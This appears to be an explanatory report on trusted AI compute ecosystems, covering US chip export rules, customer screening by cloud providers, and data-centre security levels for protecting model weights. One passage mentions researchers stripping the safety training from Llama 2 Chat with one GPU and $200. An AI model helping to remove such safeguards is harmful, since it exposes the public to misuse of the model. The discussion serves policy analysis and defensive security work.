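# Trusted AI compute ecosystems and their standards for security, customer screening and audit

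## What a trusted compute ecosystem is and who takes part

A trusted compute ecosystem is a group of chip suppliers, data-centre operators, cloud providers and customers who gain access to advanced AI computing by accepting common rules. The rules cover how members protect the machines, who may use them, and how members show outsiders that they have complied. Compute means the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, which at present comes mostly from thousands of specialised chips in data centres.

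The parts of a trusted compute ecosystem come from export-control rules, security standards, private contracts and proposals that no government has adopted, rather than from a single standard. Many of the binding rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls.

The word "trusted" has two senses here. A government that licenses chips wants to be able to trust the operator and the customer. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025) describes trust in the cloud from the customer's side, as the ability to keep its systems safe from outside attackers and from excessive access by the provider. These two kinds of trust conflict whenever a government asks a provider to look more closely at what its customers do.

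### The parties behind one chip

The supply chain for an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for AI work, starts with a designer such as Nvidia. The designer sets the chip's speed, its memory and the bandwidth of its links to other chips, and chooses its own direct buyers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) at over 90%. A foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, then makes the chip, and a packaging company assembles and tests it. Both companies know who ordered the work, but they don't normally know who will eventually use the chip, and a designer could be a front for a buyer excluded by export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated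 Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for this part of the supply chain.

The server maker mounts several accelerators in one machine, eight in Nvidia's own DGX system, and ships it. It knows the buyer and the destination, but usually little about what happens to the machine afterwards. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made chip covered by the US rules remains covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

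The data centre operator runs the building, the power supply and the physical security, and sometimes owns the servers. It decides who may enter the server hall and can switch the machines off. It can tell from the power draw that the machines are busy, but not whose work they are running.

The cloud provider rents the capacity out remotely. Renting raw capacity, on which customers run whatever software they like, is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The cloud provider probably sees more than any other party. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what such companies already collect: names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, the hardware each customer ordered and for how many hours, power consumption, and traffic between machines. Customers can fake much of the identity data but can hardly fake the billing data, because it records what the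 provider itself delivered. By design, the provider does not see the customer's code and data.

A reseller may buy computing capacity in bulk from a provider and sell it on to customers. The provider then sees one large account, while the reseller sees the customers behind it. Such layered arrangements are ordinary. Brackett reports that Oracle contracted Crusoe, a young cloud company, to build capacity for OpenAI, and that Google agreed to use CoreWeave, another newcomer, to deliver computing to OpenAI. OpenAI is well known, but it would be much harder to identify the end customer in the same structure if it were an obscure firm.

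The customer signs the contract and controls the code, the data and its staff's passwords. The end user is whoever the computation ultimately serves, which may be the customer itself or a parent company abroad. As a result, the party that can shut down the computation often doesn't know whose work is running, and no party sees the whole chain.

### Four harms and the rules they call for

The first concern for many AI developers is theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model, one of the most capable available, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A thief can therefore get the product of a huge training run without being approved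 to use the machines that produced it. Customer checks cannot stop this, because a thief does not sign up as a customer. The remedy is ordinary security: guarded premises, patched firmware, and strict separation between customers.

Diversion occurs when a chip leaves the route its exporter declared, through resale or smuggling, and ends up with someone who could not have bought it openly. Security at the intended data centre does not help if the chip never arrives there. Barnett adds that smuggled chips lack the formal records that financial and supply-chain investigators rely on. Rules against diversion require export licences, checks on buyers, and proof that the hardware reached the intended data centre and stayed there.

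When a company barred from buying advanced chips rents time on them instead, the chips stay where their licence allows them to be. A BIS rule of October 2023, summarised in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), requires sellers anywhere in the world to have a licence to supply controlled chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere, and demand moved to data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Counting the chips in those data centres would not reveal such rentals. Only a rule that requires tracing the customer's ownership and measuring how much computing it receives would cover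 them.

An admitted customer can also use compute dangerously. A real company with known owners, whose chips are in their racks, may train a system for cyber attacks or run a program that spreads like a computer worm. The safeguard against this is a rule about conduct, with some means of noticing a breach and a right to stop the work. However, protecting model weights can make breaches harder to notice. Confidential computing, which runs a job in hardware-protected memory designed to keep out even the machine's operator, guards the customer's model from a dishonest employee of the provider but hides misuse equally well.

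### Security, access control and auditability

Standards for such an ecosystem fall into three groups. Security standards protect buildings, machines, software and weights from intruders. One existing example is ITAR, the US arms-traffic regulation, which requires companies that hold arms-related data to keep it from foreign persons. Heim and colleagues cite ITAR as a precedent for AI, but note that cloud providers can't get a formal certificate of compliance with it. Many providers choose an audit by a firm certified under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

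Access-control standards determine who may buy or use chips. They rely mainly on know-your-customer (KYC) screening, which means identifying a customer, its owners and its intended use before and during service. The practice comes from banking, where anti-money-laundering standards require institutions to verify identities, keep records and act on suspicion. Because a name on a contract proves little, screeners look for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. The export rules use a narrower test, based on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The BIS remote-access rule of November 2026 requires exporters to hold records of the KYC checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers' ownership.

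Rules of this kind also need a measure of computing power. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of nearly 16 million.

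TPP measures speed, not the total number of operations in a training run, which other rules use. A limit on speed restricts how much computation a customer can do only if time is also limited. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and assume that chips reach 30% of their peak speed. On those figures, 1,000 H100s would need a little over two years to do the same work, and 10,000 would need under three months.

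Auditability standards cover the evidence that lets somebody outside a company check that it did what it promised. For example, the same November 2026 rule requires suppliers who ship advanced chips without a licence to US-headquartered users in five countries to file monthly reports. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A device can also provide technical evidence through attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and the software it is running.

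### Why compute is the point of control

An AI model needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons. Large installations are detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Hardware is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips are also quantifiable. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, with one Dutch company, ASML, making all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC's most advanced production relies on.

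Another advantage of rented compute is that a cloud provider can reduce or end a customer's access at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip once it has left (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*).

The reasoning is strongest for companies that train very large general models on other people's machines, and weak for developers of small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, at most about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The reasoning is weaker still for people who adapt an existing model. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's openly available Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. No customer threshold will catch a purchase that small, and trying to catch it would mean monitoring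 nearly everyone who uses a computer. Sastry and colleagues also recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy.

People and companies that own their hardware are another gap in customer screening. Someone with a few chips in an office has no provider to screen them. A technology company with its own data centres is easier to find, but it would be screening itself.

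Efficiency gains widen these gaps. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run needs 100,000 GPUs today, the same result in three years would take about 3,700 at the low estimate and less than one at the high estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two other ways to gain capability that thresholds on training compute don't capture. A developer can copy much of a large model's ability into a cheaper one (distillation), or get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer.

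Sastry and colleagues reply that although the cost of any fixed capability falls, the cost of the best available model keeps rising, so the leading developers remain few and visible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that researchers need compute to find the efficiencies in the first place, so restricting it may slow them down. These arguments are reasonable if the concern is who leads, but weaker if it is a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, which stays just as dangerous when it becomes cheap. In that case, controlling compute delays access to the ability, but the estimates differ too much to show by how long.

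### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that compute providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They compared these providers to airlines, which maintain security plans, keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding. These duties closely match the four roles proposed for compute providers.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility, as Heim and colleagues judged it in 2024 |
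|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects premises, hardware and networks, and with them the customer's model | Adequate against opportunists if the customer does its part; not against well-resourced, persistent experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on customers and their usage | High; providers already do it |
| Verifier | Checks identities, the type of work and the amount of compute | Likely for all three; not for details of code or training data |
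| Enforcer | Limits or ends access | High for closing an account; not yet possible for blocking one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data |

A record keeper only stores information, while a verifier checks whether a customer's claims are true. Enforcement can also be based on intelligence from the police or a regulator, without any finding by the provider.

Compute providers can easily enforce the rules technically, but doing so may hurt their business. According to Brackett, Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and a provider in that position would hesitate to cut off its main customer. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover companies that use their own machines, so that no company can avoid them by calling its usage internal. Because such a company would be both enforcer and customer, the scheme would depend on outside audits.

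### Timeline

- July 2023: A bill in Congress proposes to bar actors in China and Macau from using controlled chips through the cloud.
- October 2023: Egan and Heim propose KYC screening by compute providers, an idea that Microsoft had already raised. BIS extends its chip controls to foreign subsidiaries of restricted-country companies.
- Early 2024: The Commerce Department proposes identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers.
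- January 2025: BIS publishes its due-diligence rule for foundries and packagers, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts countries into tiers for chip exports.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 19 November 2026: The BIS remote-access rule takes effect and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

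## Deciding which operators may join

Governments control entry to a trusted compute ecosystem mainly by deciding who may receive advanced chips, which they do in five ways. The basic way is to license each shipment, based on an application in which the exporter names the goods, the recipient and the intended use. A government can also validate a facility in advance, so later shipments to it need no separate licence. It can agree with another government on a list of approved recipients. It can designate an export package, a bundle of hardware, software and services that a group of companies offers abroad. Or it can exempt operators of a certain nationality.

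| Route | Who decides | What it gives | How admission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for each shipment | BIS, with other US departments | Permission for particular goods, a particular recipient and a particular use | BIS revokes the licence or refuses the next one |
| Validated facility | A committee of US departments | Repeated shipments without separate licences | The committee votes to remove the facility |
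| Agreement between governments | The two governments set the terms; in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the US Commerce Secretary then approves each company | Licence-free chips for the bodies on a list | The approval expires, or BIS changes the list |
| Designated export package | The US Commerce Secretary, after consulting other departments | Faster licence reviews, diplomatic help and referrals for finance | In practice, when BIS refuses the export licence |
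| Exemption by nationality | Nobody, case by case: the exporter applies a test written into the rule | Chips without a licence, if the exporter files reports | The operator changes hands, the exporter stops reporting, or BIS amends the rule |

An exporter cannot take back delivered chips, so the government's checks before the first delivery matter a lot. The nationality exemption depends only on where the owner has its headquarters. When the government designates an export package, it examines the sellers, and may do so before anyone has chosen a data centre.

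### Validated data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS opened its Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) programme in October 2024. It extended an older scheme that let approved companies in China and India import certain controlled goods without getting a licence each time. Data-centre operators that applied had to tell BIS who owned them, who their current and likely customers were, and how they protected their buildings and networks. They also had to accept inspections by US officials. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy had to vote unanimously to admit an operator, but could remove one by majority vote.

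Validated status was convenient for operators, but BIS could revoke it. In August 2025 it did so, with 120 days' notice, for the Chinese chip factories of the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Those factories were validated under the older scheme, but a validated data centre would have run the same risk.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 built a worldwide system around validated data centres and sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and companies headquartered there could obtain chips fairly freely. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, for which BIS would by default refuse export licences. Most of the world, including Malaysia, India and Poland, was in the middle tier and faced caps on the chips they could obtain.

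The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total up to the end of 2027. That comes to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the cap, provided that a buyer stayed below 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. An operator that wanted to build something larger had to seek one of two kinds of validated status:

- National status let a company from outside the restricted countries install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one middle-tier country by the end of 2027.
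- Universal status was open only to companies from the top tier, and let them build in many countries on one approval. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A US company had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

Operators had to meet stricter security conditions to build at this scale. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim as giving large clusters to companies and countries willing to accept safety and security measures. A validated operator had to meet baseline standards for its premises, networks, staff and suppliers, and to report regularly to BIS on the chips it held. Several of the baseline security obligations would have applied only from 15 January 2026, according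 to JD Supra.

Under this design, a small buyer faced few checks, while a large one had to show that it could protect what it bought. It was probably the closest any government has come to a single published standard for admission. Nobody knows how well it would have worked, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, that it would not enforce it. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November remote-access rule, BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it. The rescission removed the tiers, a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, and the Data Center VEU programme, although National Law Review notes that the general VEU programme survives.

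For eighteen months, the regulations contained a rule that BIS, the agency in charge, had said it would not enforce. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that this rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, had moved part of the 2023 licence requirement for foreign branches of Chinese companies to a different place in the regulations. The part that moved covered the most powerful chips. Once BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the old requirement still applied to those chips. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did.

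### Licences for five countries

In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Under controls introduced in November, which are narrower than the old system, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers chips sent there more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

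BIS reviews each application on its merits. According to National Law Review, it considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the host country's export controls work, and how far that country's government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. An operator can do little about the last two, so BIS could reject a well-guarded data centre because the local customs service is weak.

The requirement does not apply to recipients that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter files monthly reports. This exemption is much narrower than the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered companies from 18 allied countries. A Japanese or German operator in Singapore now needs a licence, while an American one does not. Reporting is the exemption's only other condition, and the reports give BIS very little information about how well the recipient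 protects the chips.

### The same order from two operators in Malaysia

Suppose two operators in Malaysia each order 100 servers with eight H100s apiece. Each order contains 800 chips, with an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million. One operator is a subsidiary of an American company, and a Malaysian family owns the other.

An American-owned operator must show the exporter that its ultimate parent is in the United States and name any other end users. The exporter can then ship without a licence. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the exporter must file a report by the first business day of the following month. If the servers leave on 12 January 2027, the report is due on 1 February.

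The exporter dealing with the Malaysian-owned operator must apply for a licence and wait for a decision. The operator will have to explain its ownership, customers and plans, and documenting its security will strengthen its case. It can no longer seek approval as a validated data centre, and it cannot use most of the exceptions in the export rules. BIS allowed goods already in transit on 19 November 2026 to arrive without a licence within 30 days if they had not needed one before.

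Both operators must give the exporter information about their customers, because a separate worldwide control covers data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies and others from restricted countries. One such customer renting all 100 servers would exceed that threshold. Malaysian law also applies to both operators. *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025) reports that anyone exporting high-performance US AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needs a permit. For goods that Malaysia does not already list as strategic, the owner must notify the authorities 30 days in advance. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the Malaysian trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These measures could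 help the Malaysian-owned operator, since BIS weighs the quality of the host country's controls.

The two operators may have identical buildings, guards and firewalls, yet one gets its servers at once while the other may never get them. One reason to favour the American company is that US courts can easily act against its parent, which also has a business at home to lose. The parent therefore has a motive to obey the export rules, but this does not make the data centre any harder to break into.

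The Malaysian-owned operator could probably also lease its data halls to a US cloud provider that brings its own servers, since the exemption applies, according to National Law Review, where the ultimate consignee or end user is American. The operator would earn rent, but the provider would control the machines.

### The approved list in the United Arab Emirates

The United States treats the UAE differently. In May 2025, the two governments agreed a framework for technology cooperation, which includes a one-gigawatt AI data centre as the start of a planned five-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. BIS then implemented the agreement through *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Under this rule, in force since 10 July 2026, exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the recipient and every end user are on BIS's list.

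The list has three parts. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, are on it without having to apply. So are eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The third part consists of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its cloud business, Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. They are supposed to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, but Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define that phrase.

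Other operators can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS says it will consider US security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record and ability to comply, but it has not published a security standard for applicants. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls this an "undefined advisory opinion process". The general bans on certain uses and users still apply when an operator is on the list, so exporters must still watch for signs of diversion.

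In the same rule, BIS says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted the Commerce Secretary to testify about the security risks. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. The payment does not prove that MGX received a favour, but outsiders cannot tell a security judgment from a political one when a government admits companies at its discretion and publishes no criteria. This makes a place on the list weaker evidence that a company can be trusted.

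An unlisted operator in the UAE may still have a better chance of getting a licence than an operator in Malaysia. A&O Shearman describes the policy for licence applications from the UAE as a presumption of approval, whereas applications from the five countries are reviewed case by case with no presumption either way. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE arrangement to become the template for other partners in the Gulf and beyond.

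### Microsoft and G42

G42 had already been through a different kind of admission in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. Because of G42's earlier ties to Chinese suppliers, the two companies also signed an assurance agreement, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. G42 made binding promises in it about security and about who could use the technology. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke those promises.

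A contract like this can be far more detailed than a regulation, and arbitration in London spares Microsoft from relying on the UAE courts. Its weakness is that Microsoft would have to enforce it by bringing a case against its own regional partner, a company in which it holds a large stake. The US government's main means of control was still the export licence, which Microsoft needed for the chips in any case.

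The effects of these private arrangements may outlast the contract. Morgan Lewis reports that certain UAE companies built compliance systems to meet the physical-security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion conditions of earlier US approvals. It expects those systems to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region. If so, the working standard for admission will come from what a few companies negotiated, and newcomers may find it hard to learn what it requires.

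### Conditions on chip sales to China

BIS set out its conditions for China in much more detail. Until January 2026, by default it refused licences for advanced chips going there. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200.

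The applicant has to supply a long set of certifications. Several of them protect American supply. For example, the total computing power of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Others deal with who will use the chips:

- The recipient must describe its KYC procedures for keeping out military users and other prohibited parties, including those who would connect remotely.
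- The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there.
- If the recipient rents out computing capacity, it may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users who do not appear in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. It also may not let prohibited parties use algorithms trained on them.
- The applicant must describe the physical security of the site.

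Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. It only confirms that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application, which is the easiest thing to verify. No independent body has to visit the data centre or test the recipient's customer checks. BIS says it will routinely check that certifications are accurate, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but inside China it has to rely heavily on what the recipient and the exporter tell it.

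Oddly, the policy also allows case-by-case review of H200s going to a Chinese company's data centre in China, while BIS still applies a presumption of denial to the same chips for that company's data centre in Malaysia. Tariff revenue may partly explain the difference. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links it to a 25% tariff that the government collects when such chips enter the United States on their way to foreign customers.

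### Export packages and Pax Silica

The American AI Exports Program has the opposite aim of selling more. President Trump ordered it in July 2025 to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad. The government renamed it the American SI Exports Program after a later executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language.

A consortium that wants a standing place in the American AI Exports Program must cover five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security, and applications. On security, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, the Commerce Department considers the consortium's approach to export controls, end use and cybersecurity, and whether its cybersecurity design is consistent with recognised standards. The department uses these criteria to choose between proposals, and they do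 not set a minimum standard that a data centre must pass. Foreign companies may take part if they are not from China and no Chinese person or company controls them.

The U.S. Department of Commerce offers selected consortia priority in export licence reviews, access to federal credit programmes and direct support from US officials (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). Selection does not guarantee a licence, loan or order (unwire.hk, *特朗普政府擬選逾 20 間 AI「國家冠軍」 NVIDIA、OpenAI 入圍助拓海外市場*, 2026). The foreign operator that buys a package still has to qualify under the ordinary export rules.

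The department received 78 proposals by July 2026 and named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that a second phase would open on 30 November, in which companies can apply for single deals without offering every layer. It is too early to judge whether the consortia's customers are any more secure than other buyers.

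Pax Silica is a State Department initiative, begun in December 2025, to work with allied countries to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Its founding declaration states shared aims, such as protecting sensitive technology from hostile control, and lets each government decide how to pursue them. In August 2026 the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Taking part in Pax Silica does not seem to have much influence on BIS's decisions about chips. Singapore was at the founding summit, and eleven months later it was one of the five countries for which exporters need a licence.

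### Does wide admission spread standards or risk?

Supporters of wide admission argue that the United States can attach conditions only to technology it sells. If an operator in Indonesia or Brazil buys Chinese chips instead, no American rule on security or customers will apply to it. The exports programme follows this reasoning. According to Mondaq, each consortium must identify its foreign competitors, and a proposal is more likely to succeed if American involvement could affect whether a buyer chooses US or Chinese technology.

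The argument depends on some buyers otherwise going elsewhere. Winter-Levy and Tawil doubt that the programme will attract such buyers. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), they urge the administration to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft and warn against approving deals that companies would have made anyway. In such deals, the government gives its support without getting any security in return.

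Those who want narrower admission point out that every new operator adds premises, staff and customers to check. US officials disagree on this point, according to Unwire.hk, with some wanting tighter rules on transshipment and others wanting more countries to buy American. Malaysia's recent history gives some support to the cautious side. While BIS declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could send advanced chips to most buyers there without a licence. The chips spread quickly without an accompanying American security standard, and Chinese companies came to rent them.

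But access to American chips, and the prospect of losing it, seems to have changed Malaysian law. Malaysia's government introduced the permit rule of July 2025 while the United States was pressing it to stop chips from reaching China. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* argues that the policy effectively made the country an extension of US export controls.

Admitting many operators is therefore defensible when they have to meet conditions and somebody verifies that they do. Most current US routes are weak on this point. American-owned operators in the five countries only have to appear in reports, the UAE list has no published security standard, and the exports programme assesses sellers. The AI Diffusion Rule did tie how much an operator could buy to its security, but its country caps would have kept many operators small however well they protected their machines.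 A fair test would compare thefts and diversions at approved operators with those at individually licensed operators, but no government has published such figures.

### The objection from governments that want their own infrastructure

Many governments want sovereign infrastructure, meaning computing capacity that operates under their own law and that no foreign state can switch off or withhold. They object to a department in Washington deciding which of their companies may buy advanced chips. The European Commission complained about the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as the United States announced it, because only ten of the EU's 27 member states were in its top tier.

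The later rules give such governments new reasons to object. The exemption in the five countries gives American cloud providers an advantage over local competitors, who must wait for a licence. In the UAE, the approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, which a state would normally use to run a national cloud. A country that has built up its own AI company is also unlikely to welcome a rule under which the company is expected to become American within nine months.

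Defenders of the US system reply that a country can have considerable sovereignty while using American chips. It can own the building, keep the data under its own law and train its own models. The single-deal phase of the exports programme makes this easier, because a buyer can take the hardware from an American consortium and supply the other layers itself. Defenders add that few countries could make advanced chips alone, and that a government that turns to Chinese suppliers will depend on Beijing instead.

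This is a good answer for data and models, but it does not settle who controls the supply of hardware. US conditions still apply to the chips after delivery. A foreign data centre that later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies needs American permission, whatever its own government thinks. The terms of admission can also change quickly. BIS released the rule for the five countries on 16 November 2026, put it into force three days later, and gave the public 60 days after that to comment.

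## Securing the data centre and the cloud platform

An operator with advanced chips must protect the machines and the models that run on them. How much protection it needs depends on which attackers it wants to stop. Ordinary locks and firewalls won't stop a foreign intelligence service, and the measures that might stop one would make a normal cloud business unworkable.

### RAND's five security levels

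Most recent work starts from a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), a US research institute, asked how somebody might steal a frontier model. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. They then estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and defined five levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand:

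- Security Level 1 (SL1) is enough against amateurs.
- SL2 is enough against capable professionals who put limited effort into any one target.
- SL3 is enough against cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4 is enough against the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies.
- SL5 is enough against those agencies' highest-priority operations.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the attacker at the top level to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and with access that a state has built up over decades.

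The scale's levels are rough categories based on expert judgement rather than measurement. RAND averaged the experts' estimates of what each attacker could do, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods.

RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that its developer has already published. A provider that hosts only open models can use a lower security level, although it still has customers' data to protect. For closed models, it would make more sense to set the level by the most valuable model at a site than by the site's size, which the AI Diffusion Rule relied on, because even a small site may hold a complete copy of the weights.

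### Progress towards the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chip features. It is an overlay, a set of additions to an existing standard. That standard is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

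The draft is mainly for a company whose models carry out much of its AI research. All such work would take place on a network with no outside connections, and the weights would be kept in even more isolated enclaves within it. The company could develop models on this network but could not serve them to the public over the internet.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers sites that only run finished models. RAND argues that companies could build such sites to SL5 today with proven technology, including data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. The sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial cloud provider could not offer its normal service under these conditions, because its customers expect to connect from anywhere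 and run their own software.

SL3 is probably a more realistic target for most providers. The programme of a NIST workshop (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published by NIST, surveys threats to the computing environment as groundwork for later guidelines. It leaves the building, the staff and the supply chain to separate work. Operators therefore can't yet adopt a finished US standard for an AI data centre at any of the five levels.

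### Site and staff

Physical security is meant to stop people who follow an employee through a door, bribe a technician or eavesdrop from outside. Thiergart and colleagues borrow most of their measures from the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Machines with access to the weights would stand in a closed, windowless shell. The shell needs radio shielding because a skilled eavesdropper can recover data from the signals that electronic equipment emits. Staff would enter through a mantrap, a small chamber with two interlocking doors. Only those with the highest internal clearance could go in without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

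The two-person rule is expensive in an AI data centre because parts break often. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware failures occur daily and sometimes hourly. Keeping two cleared people on site day and night takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. An operator also has to plan the shell before building the data centre, since adding one later would mean moving the machines out.

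Background checks are the weakest part of this layer. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting and monitoring, but leave open whether a private company can detect agents of foreign states without help from its own government.

### Hardware and firmware

Firmware is the built-in software that controls a device and starts it up before the operating system loads. An attacker who alters it can keep control of a server even after the operator wipes the disks and reinstalls everything on them. Guo and Tomlinson single out the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer inside each server. Administrators use it to restart the machine, change its start-up settings and install firmware remotely, and an intruder who takes it over can do the same.

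The main defence is secure boot. The server contains a key that nobody can change, and uses it to check the signature on the first piece of start-up software. That software checks the next piece, and so on until the operating system is running. Secure boot blocks altered firmware, but not flawed firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Operators therefore have to install updates quickly, which means testing them and taking expensive machines out of service.

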